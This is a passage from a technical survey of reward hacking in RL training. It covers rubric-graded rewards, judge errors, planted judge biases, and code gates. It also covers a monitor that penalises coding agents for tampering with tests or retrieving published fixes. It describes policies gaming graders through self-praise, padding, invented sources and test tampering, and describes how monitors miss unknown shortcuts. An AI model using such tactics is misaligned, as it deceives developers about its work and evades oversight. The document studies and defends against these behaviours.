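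Collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs addresses the cause of over-optimization more directly. When Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent without them, it learned to volley endlessly. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so each further round would add less than the one before.

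*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, using small models and a gold reward model in place of human judges. After one round, gold scores became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds they stayed positive. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

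The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although it helped more when the models were larger.

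### Reward models that reason first

A conventional reward model produces its score directly, while a generative one writes an analysis of the responses before giving its preference. Developers can also give a generative model a rubric to follow. *Think Twice* (2025) compares both kinds on three benchmarks. Reasoning models with more than 14 billion parameters generally did better than conventional ones, but smaller ones could do much worse. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 64.3, while a 70-billion-parameter conventional model averaged 78.8. The conventional model scored 95.1 on the original RewardBench but only about 71 on each of the other two, so a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

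*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges as sources of training reward. The judges had 1.7 billion parameters, and a much larger model served as the gold standard. Every policy eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge. With non-reasoning judges, the larger model's score for the policy dropped to a very low level. With reasoning judges, that score peaked higher and then fell less as training continued.

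Reasoning doesn't always make a grader harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues found that it made graders easier to exploit, but those graders only had to match an answer to a reference. Judging an open-ended response requires more analysis, which may be why reasoning helped there.

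## Rubrics graded by a language model

A reward model combines everything its raters liked into one number, so it is hard to tell why an answer scored well. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, and a language model judges whether the answer meets them. Developers can read and edit the list, but the model being trained can learn to exploit both gaps in the list and the judge's mistakes.

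### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt usually has its own criteria, and each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a flaw. The judge decides whether each criterion holds for the answer, giving $g_k = 1$ for yes and $g_k = 0$ for no. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

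$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns a criterion's weight by having a desired property or by avoiding a flaw. Dividing the earned weight by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

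Two invented answers both calculate 780 mEq. The careful one recommends 150 and briefly explains why. The dangerous one repeats the patient's blood values, urges caution because the acidosis is so severe, and warns about overcorrection, but still recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Careful answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
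| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 23 | | 18 | 11 |

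The careful answer's reward is 18/23, or 0.78, and the dangerous one's is 0.48. These rewards rank the two answers correctly, but if a group of rollouts averages 0.35, GRPO will make the dangerous answer more likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, in which easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

### Separate verdicts or one overall grade

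Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using a rubric. In the first, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and code adds up the weights, as above. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either medical or science prompts, about 20,000 of each, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other language models had written the rubrics from reference answers.

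The single grade did best. Compared with having the same judge grade from 1 to 10 without a rubric, using the rubric gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The improvement was small against a stronger baseline, in which the judge compared each answer with the reference answer.

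A further experiment, which trained on HealthBench's own prompts, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
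| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on the reference answer added about 4 more. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy rubrics would do well on it. The gain on GPQA, which doesn't have this problem, was much smaller.

Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without one. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the rubric made almost no difference (25.0% with it and 24.9% without).

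Separate verdicts scored lower, but they record which criteria earned each reward, so a developer can check whether the answer met them.

### When the judge credits criteria that were not met

Mahmoud and colleagues used such records to distinguish mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each subject.

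Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. Let $N_k = 1$ if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

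With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's rewards kept rising while the panel's leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

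The rate reflects more than exploitation. It was already 39% at the first check, when the policy had had little time to learn the judge's weaknesses. It can also rise if real improvement slows while the judge keeps making random mistakes, because those mistakes then make up a larger share of new credits. Scores on HealthBench, which a different model graded, are better evidence that quality fell. Under training with the weak judge, scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 at step 350 and were still at 0.316 at step 450. Each result comes from a single training run.

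Mahmoud and colleagues had a model explain 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types. Applied to the bicarbonate rubric, they look like this:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. It might credit the dangerous answer for showing the steps to 780 mEq, although the answer never gives a reduced dose. That mistake alone would raise the answer's reward from 0.48 to 0.61.
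- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something the answer only implies. A recommendation of 150 mEq might earn the points for explaining why the correction is partial, even if the answer gives no reason.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic. A remark about "careful dosing" might count as recommending 150 mEq.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The judges already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to solve the problem.

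### A warning signal from the policy itself

Having three frontier models grade every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the self-internalization gap is

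$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

The gap is normally negative. If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, $\Delta$ is about −0.29. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it.

This is useful because the policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, but never scored the policy's ordinary answers above about 0.38. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own reward kept rising until the end of training, or nearly the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

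The signal measures only progress toward the rubric. With the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without access to the rubric rated the answers as worse than before.

### Which of a judge's biases a policy finds first

GPT-4o-mini has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to study any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: a specific word, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could estimate when each policy began to exploit the bonus.

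| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following: odds ratio, first exploited | Health questions: odds ratio, first exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Specific word | 1.09, step 116 | 0.91, step 91 |
| Phrase of blessing | Not exploited | 1.02, step 68 |
| Particular format | 0.86, step 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 0.53, step 478 | 0.57, step 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Policies generally exploited those features sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with good answers. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in their arithmetic experiments, where triggers that accompanied correct answers spread even when they were rare. But six runs with one small model can't establish a precise relationship. In the two runs where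 the policy never exploited the bonus, the feature may have been too rare on that kind of task for the policy to discover it in the time available.

Policies usually adopted a feature quickly once they had found it. The exception was the format, which the original model produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to appear, so a short test run could easily have missed it, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

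Judges can also have this bias without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a policy that earned high scores by claiming its answers were correct. When the judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### When the rubric leaves out flaws

A judge that applies an incomplete rubric correctly can still reward bad answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before reinforcement learning. Frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

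On a scale of 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher for completeness (from 4.56 to 5.63) but lower for factual correctness (4.85 to 4.00), relevance (5.91 to 4.82), and conciseness (5.71 to 2.80). The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct throughout or avoiding something. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. Adding a sentence is therefore likely to increase the reward and unlikely to reduce it, even if the sentence is false.

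The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. As answers to a prompt met more of the criteria that require certain content, they became longer and made more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not rise, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

The judges' instructions may also have exaggerated the preference for the original model, because they required judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The overall rating fell less on HealthBench's questions (0.24 points) than on the main test prompts (1.02 points).

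### Rubrics that reward unsupported claims

A criterion can also be false, because language models write most of the rubrics used in training and can misread the evidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* pairs each of its 169 unanswerable questions with a certificate, a list of what an honest answer may and may not claim.

The rubric that treated missing evidence as a probability of zero was for a question about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and COVID-19. The question required a single percentage for the chance that the drug prevents certain outcomes, stated without hedging but faithful to the documents. The rubric, written by Claude Sonnet, gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for giving 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that the documents reported no prevention trials. An answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents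 don't support any estimate, scored 36.

To find such cases, the benchmark has one model write a rubric and a second model, the attacker, write an answer designed to score well on it. A judge grades the attacker's answer and an honest one, and a verifier checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer fails this check but scores at least as high as the honest one.

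Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the questions. Attackers exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 hard questions, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. The researchers chose those questions because attacks on them had already succeeded against at least two of three models, so the higher rates don't represent ordinary tasks. Attackers never exploited rubrics that followed the certificates on the 45 questions, but this result follows partly from the study's design, because the verifier used the same certificates.

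The exploit rates depend heavily on the verifier, the model that checks the certificates. The researchers reused the same 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the attacks on them and the judge's scores, and changed only the verifier. The share of rubrics exploited was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the verifier, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two verifiers flagged every attack that Opus flagged and many more. An exploit rate from this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which verifier was used.

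Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on luck. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard question, attacks succeeded against some but not all of the six on 27 of the 45 questions.

The attackers could read the rubrics, which a policy in training normally can't. Their success shows that a high-scoring dishonest answer exists, but not how soon a policy would find it. The policy gets many attempts, though, and it would produce a confident number without trying to cheat.

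### Better judges, quotations and penalties

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points with a stronger judge instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But stronger judges cost more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. They also can't penalize a flaw that the rubric omits.

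Developers can use fewer resources by requiring the judge to quote the words that satisfy each criterion. This should make the judge less likely to give credit for content an answer doesn't state or for unsupported claims that the answer is correct. It helps less with false statements, because the judge can quote those too. Developers can also use code to reject some answers before the judge grades them.

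Criteria that penalize flaws help fill gaps in a rubric only if they describe mistakes the policy makes. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without penalties that a language model had written in advance. They suggest that models are bad at guessing which mistakes will matter. The test measured only HealthBench scores, so it doesn't rule out a benefit to accuracy or conciseness.

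*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to find flaws without guessing. A model receives several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and identifies the flaws that the high-scoring answers share. Those flaws become new negative criteria. The method was designed for reward models trained on comparisons, but it could also find gaps in a rubric.

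*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers another fix, which is to group criteria and award their points only if an answer meets all of them. If the bicarbonate rubric gave its 10 points for applying the formula and recommending 150 mEq only to answers that did both, the dangerous answer's reward would fall from 0.48 to 0.26, and the careful one's would stay at 0.78. The judge should still rule on each criterion separately and let code combine the verdicts, because judges often accept compound criteria that are only partly met.

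### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick for a generic criterion such as "well organized" and use it on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The grader scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

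If each criterion has an independent chance $f$ of being dropped, the expected difference between an answer's weighted score and its group's average simply shrinks by a factor of $1-f$. GRPO's division by the spread largely cancels this, so a trick still gains as much on average. What changes is the noise. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. The variance that dropout adds is

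$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting a single criterion of weight 6, and another by meeting six criteria of weight 1, with $\delta_k = 1$ throughout for simplicity. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an expected lead of 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The model may therefore learn more slowly from an advantage that rests on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

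They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to questions from other benchmarks. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
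| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so stopping at the peak would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. But that requires a way to tell when quality peaks, while dropout adds no judge calls.

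Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The benefit also varied among smaller models. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria didn't help in medicine.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it gave better results in both subjects at every model size.

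### Repairing rubrics before and during training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find a rubric's weaknesses before the policy does. One model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy every criterion. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms that it has a serious flaw, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only for "Paris", so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the revision added a check on the location.

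The researchers tested the rubrics by how often they ranked the better of two answers higher. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method. Most of the gain depended on having a model write deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

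They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the size of the benefit varied. On a benchmark that corrects for length, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a win rate of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics, and 24.3% with repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. Another language model did the grading, and the experiments didn't directly measure exploitation during training. If the model that confirms flaws is wrong, its mistake can end up in the rubric.

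A repaired rubric can still become outdated as the policy changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to keep revising criteria during training. It also adjusts the weights of groups of criteria while preserving the original requirements. But changing weights can backfire. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments on medicine, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ scored 27.0 late in training, below the 28.2 for training without any remedy. The criteria that best separate the answers may be the ones the policy is gaming in some of them.

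### Rewriting a weak criterion

The bicarbonate rubric's only penalty is 1 point for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. The dangerous answer avoids this penalty by including a one-sentence warning, but it still recommends the dose it warned about. The criterion tests only whether an answer mentions the risk, although what matters is the treatment the patient would receive.

A better version would be "recommends a total of more than 200 mEq of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours", with a weight of −10. The limit is only an illustration, and a clinician would have to set the real one. The total weight is now 32. The careful answer's reward rises from 0.78 to 27/32, or 0.84, and the dangerous answer's falls from 0.48 to 10/32, or 0.31.

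The new criterion has the three properties that Yang, Zhang and colleagues require of a repaired rubric. It checks one thing, it includes the number the judge needs, and it doesn't duplicate another criterion, since an answer can fail to recommend 150 mEq without recommending too much. The judge can also quote the dose that breaks the limit. Adding warnings or listing both 150 and 780 mEq as options no longer helps. A policy could still avoid the penalty by recommending no dose, but it would then lose the 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq.

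## Combining code checks with judged rewards

Code can confirm that a report's sources exist, but only a judge can decide whether the report reads well. How the designer combines the two results into one reward determines what the policy can neglect without losing reward.

### A report with invented sources

Suppose the task is to write a report with ten citations. Code looks up each citation in a database of publications, and the citation score $c$ is the share it finds. A judge gives the writing a score $q$ from 0 to 1. An honest draft cites ten real sources but is a little dry, so its writing scores 0.6. Two other drafts are more fluent and each score 0.9, but one has six invented sources and the other has one.

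The simplest combination is a weighted sum, $R = wc + (1-w)q$. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a guide to a toolkit for building training environments, gives a coding example with weights of 0.7 for passing tests and 0.3 for style. The table shows results with $w$ set to 0.7 and to 0.3, and with a gate that awards the writing score only if every citation is real.

| Draft | Sum, citations 30% | Sum, citations 70% | Gate |
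|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Six invented sources | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |
| One invented source | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The draft with six invented sources scores higher than the honest one whenever citations have less than a third of the weight, and the draft with one invented source does so until they have more than three quarters. A weighted sum lets the policy neglect any component whose weight is too small to reward the effort it takes, and a small violation usually lowers the total score only slightly.

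A weighted sum also lets errors in the judge's score offset failures of the code check. Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If writing has 70% of the weight and a flattering closing line raised the writing score by 0.2, the line would add 0.14 to the reward. Each invented source lowers the reward by 0.03, so the line would offset the penalty for four invented sources.

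The gate removes this trade, but it allows the policy to neglect anything that neither the code nor the judge checks. A citation to a real but irrelevant paper passes, and so does a report with no citations, unless the code also requires a minimum number. Even with a minimum, the gate favors citing as few sources as possible. If the policy invents each source with a probability of 10%, a report with ten citations passes 35% of the time and one with thirty passes 4% of the time. At a 4% pass rate, about 71% of groups of eight reports contain none that pass, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

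Gates also magnify false negatives. If the database lacks 3% of real sources, 26% of honest ten-citation reports get no reward. Under the sum, each missing source would lower the reward by 0.03 or 0.07. A gate therefore suits requirements that code can check almost without error and that the policy already meets some of the time.

Developers use gates mostly for code. For programs that produce images or web pages, *PrismaCoder* (2026) gives no reward to a rollout that fails to run or render, and otherwise uses a judge's rubric score. A blank page would pass that gate, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) uses a stricter gate. A model estimates how a program's running time grows with input size, and the policy gets a reward for efficiency only if the program passes every test. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Posterior-GRPO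 likewise rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code works. Placing a gate first also saves money, because the judge doesn't grade programs that fail.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), from Meta, describes a compromise between a sum and a gate. The code check sorts rollouts into passing and failing groups, and a reward model ranks them within each group's range of scores. If failing reports could score 0 to 0.4 and passing ones 0.6 to 1, the honest draft would get 0.84 and the two others 0.36. In mathematics training, this method worked better than either the checker or the reward model alone. It also gives more weight to difficult prompts, so the ranges may not explain the whole gain. When every rollout for a prompt fails, the policy still learns, but only to raise the reward model's score. In the report example, it could learn to invent more persuasive sources. Ranking the failures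 by their share of real citations would avoid this.

### Asking a judge only when code is unsure

Code can also settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a judge, as in hybrid answer checkers that send a model only the answers that code rejects. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, tested this on choosing the better of two responses. Several small programs vote, and a language model decides when they disagree or the combined vote is close. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the combination was 5% more accurate than the model alone and 2.9 times as fast. For most small models, accuracy peaked when the programs sent between 32% and 42% of the pairs to the model.

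When the code is confident but wrong, the judge never gets to correct it. Such cases were common enough to matter, since an idealized router that passed on exactly the pairs the programs got wrong would have done better still. Training would reward a policy for producing more of them. The policy could also learn to produce uncertain cases if the judge is more lenient than the code. For example, if a judge decides whether a citation is plausible whenever the database has no match, the policy can cite invented conference talks and internal reports, which no database would be expected to contain, instead of real sources.

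*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead limits what the judge does on criteria that code can score. The judge is told to find the relevant value in the response but not to assess whether it is correct, and a scoring tool then scores it. For the report, a judge could extract the citations from the text and code could look them up in a database. Persuasive writing wouldn't help an invented paper pass this check, although the judge might miss a citation or change a garbled one to the name of a real paper.

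### Compiling criteria into code

A language model can also write grading programs once, instead of grading every output itself. Huang, Qiu and Sala had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs based on ten criteria, such as logical coherence. Each program scores both responses in a pair and votes for one only if the gap between their scores is large enough. The researchers used 500 labeled pairs to set these thresholds and select the most accurate programs, fewer than 20 per dataset. A statistical model then estimated each program's accuracy from how often it agreed with the others, and weighted its votes accordingly.

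Across five preference datasets, the programs chose the preferred response 78.1% of the time. They were about as accurate as a language model with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7%, so the programs made about 50% more mistakes than it did.

The lost accuracy reflects the limits of what code can measure. The example program for coherence compares the vocabulary of successive passages and subtracts points for contradictions and for text that breaks off. A response could keep its vocabulary consistent by repeating the same few terms, even if its argument made no sense. Adding unsupported citations to one of two equally good responses also changed 20% of the programs' verdicts, and 17% after a coding agent had edited the programs to reduce such biases. For the language models in the same test, the figure ranged from 2% to 27%.

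Huang, Qiu and Sala used the programs to label 20,000 pairs for training reward models, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The labels cost about $7, compared with roughly $300 to $360 for GPT-4's. On RewardBench, the resulting reward models averaged 55.8% and 61.6%, compared with 52.2% and 57.5% for those trained on GPT-4's labels. The programs' labels were therefore competitive in this setup, but guessing would get about 50%, so these scores don't show that the labels produced a good reward model. On test data from the original datasets, the models trained on GPT-4's labels were 5 to 7 points more accurate.

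*Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a method in which a coding model turns the criteria for each prompt into a scoring program that supplies the training reward. Chauhan reports that training ran more than twice as fast as with a generative reward model, but the policy scored 70.05 on creative writing, compared with 72.72 when trained with the generative reward model. Training speeds up by much less than the 47-fold speedup in judging because generating rollouts also takes time. If judging takes half of a training run, making it 47 times faster shortens the run by only about half.

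Chauhan doubts that code can capture "emotional resonance" or empathy, and notes that the method's evaluation didn't test whether it can. If a program checks only for sympathetic phrases, the policy can earn reward for sympathy that doesn't fit the situation. Chauhan also calls the compiled rewards non-hackable, which is too strong. Running the same code every time removes random variation, but it also means that an exploit earns reward every time, as the word "python" did for Egashira and colleagues.

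Compilation looks more promising for factual criteria. *JET* (2026) develops judges that estimate how much reward an agent's attempt will earn. The judges' code alone was off by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.117 when a language model added its own assessment. In one attempt, the agent chose the wrong size, a kind of mistake that code can detect, and got a reward of 0.83.

### Tests, a task filter and a monitor for bug fixes

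The Qwen Team's experiments in *The Verification Horizon* use code checks and a judge at different stages. For bug fixes, hidden tests determine the basic reward. Before training, a judge removes tasks where the description is unclear or the tests don't match it. This judge is an agent that can explore the repository and run commands. Compared with human labels, its best version identified whether the tests matched the description with 76% precision and 87% recall.

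Tasks the policy never solved were much more likely to be badly specified, so a low success rate doesn't by itself mean a task is hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of the benchmark but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

The filter can't stop a policy from passing good tests by dishonest means. Before training, the team had removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access where a task didn't need it. In these environments, rollouts in which the agent tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% overall, while rollouts in which it retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time. These are only correlations. For example, an agent may be more likely to tamper with tests when a bug is hard.

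The team therefore added a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, network access and edits for known shortcuts, such as opening the original pull request, and penalized them. Another agent regularly reviewed recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. In the table, clean and hacked solutions both pass the tests, but only hacked ones trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the two.

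| Benchmark | Clean: without → with monitor | Hacked: without → with monitor | All passing: without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

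The overall pass rate fell by almost 8 points. A developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because the same monitor supplied the training penalty and decided which solutions counted as hacked. If the policy had learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognize, those solutions would not have been counted. The figures may also understate the unmonitored model's ability, since it might have fixed some of the bugs without looking up the answer. The paper's introduction credits the improvement to the filter and the monitor together, but this comparison varies only the monitor.

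Even with all three parts, the policy can neglect anything the tests and the monitor's list don't cover. The team notes that a patch hiding a symptom earns the same reward as one fixing the cause.

### Judges that run the program

For web pages, the team first used a judge that evaluated source code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items. Its rankings of eight models correlated strongly with human rankings (0.81 to 0.91). But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons, though ties may account for part of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between individual outputs, so a judge that ranks models well can still be a poor source of reward.

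During training, policies learned to raise this judge's scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The team replaced that judge with one that operates the page. A planner lists all the clicks, scrolls and form entries in advance, a browser carries them out, and a model grades the recording against the checklist. Policies trained with this interactive judge got higher test scores, and their code stayed about the same length.

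The team attributes this to rewarding what the page does instead of how its code looks. That is probably right, but the interactive judge also receives the source code, so some padding could still influence it. A policy can also neglect any feature that the planned actions don't reach. In a separate experiment, the team sampled four pages per prompt and used the interactive judge to choose which to train on. This raised a model's score on a human evaluation from 78 to 84, but the team didn't compare this with selection by the older judge.

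Running the output matters for whole programs too. The team built an agent that grades a complete codebase against its specification, but early versions often read the code without running it. Others fixed bugs before grading or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four candidates in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%. Fine-tuning on 9,139 examples the agent rated highly gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Using all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so filtering partly made up for having less data.

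The team also used developers' replies to a coding assistant to judge its work. A model labeled each reply as approval, rejection or neither, and training made rejected behavior less likely. The trained model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. Developers' replies reflect what the user wanted more directly than tests do, but only 3.5% of them expressed approval, and a user can approve work without noticing a mistake in it.

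### Whether graders must be rebuilt as the policy improves

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their graders. Its best example is the monitor. Without one, clean solutions declined sharply late in training while the tests kept passing, and the shortcuts that policies found depended on what they had learned to do. But the main experiments only compare an updated monitor with no monitor. Showing that the updates mattered would require a comparison with a frozen monitor.

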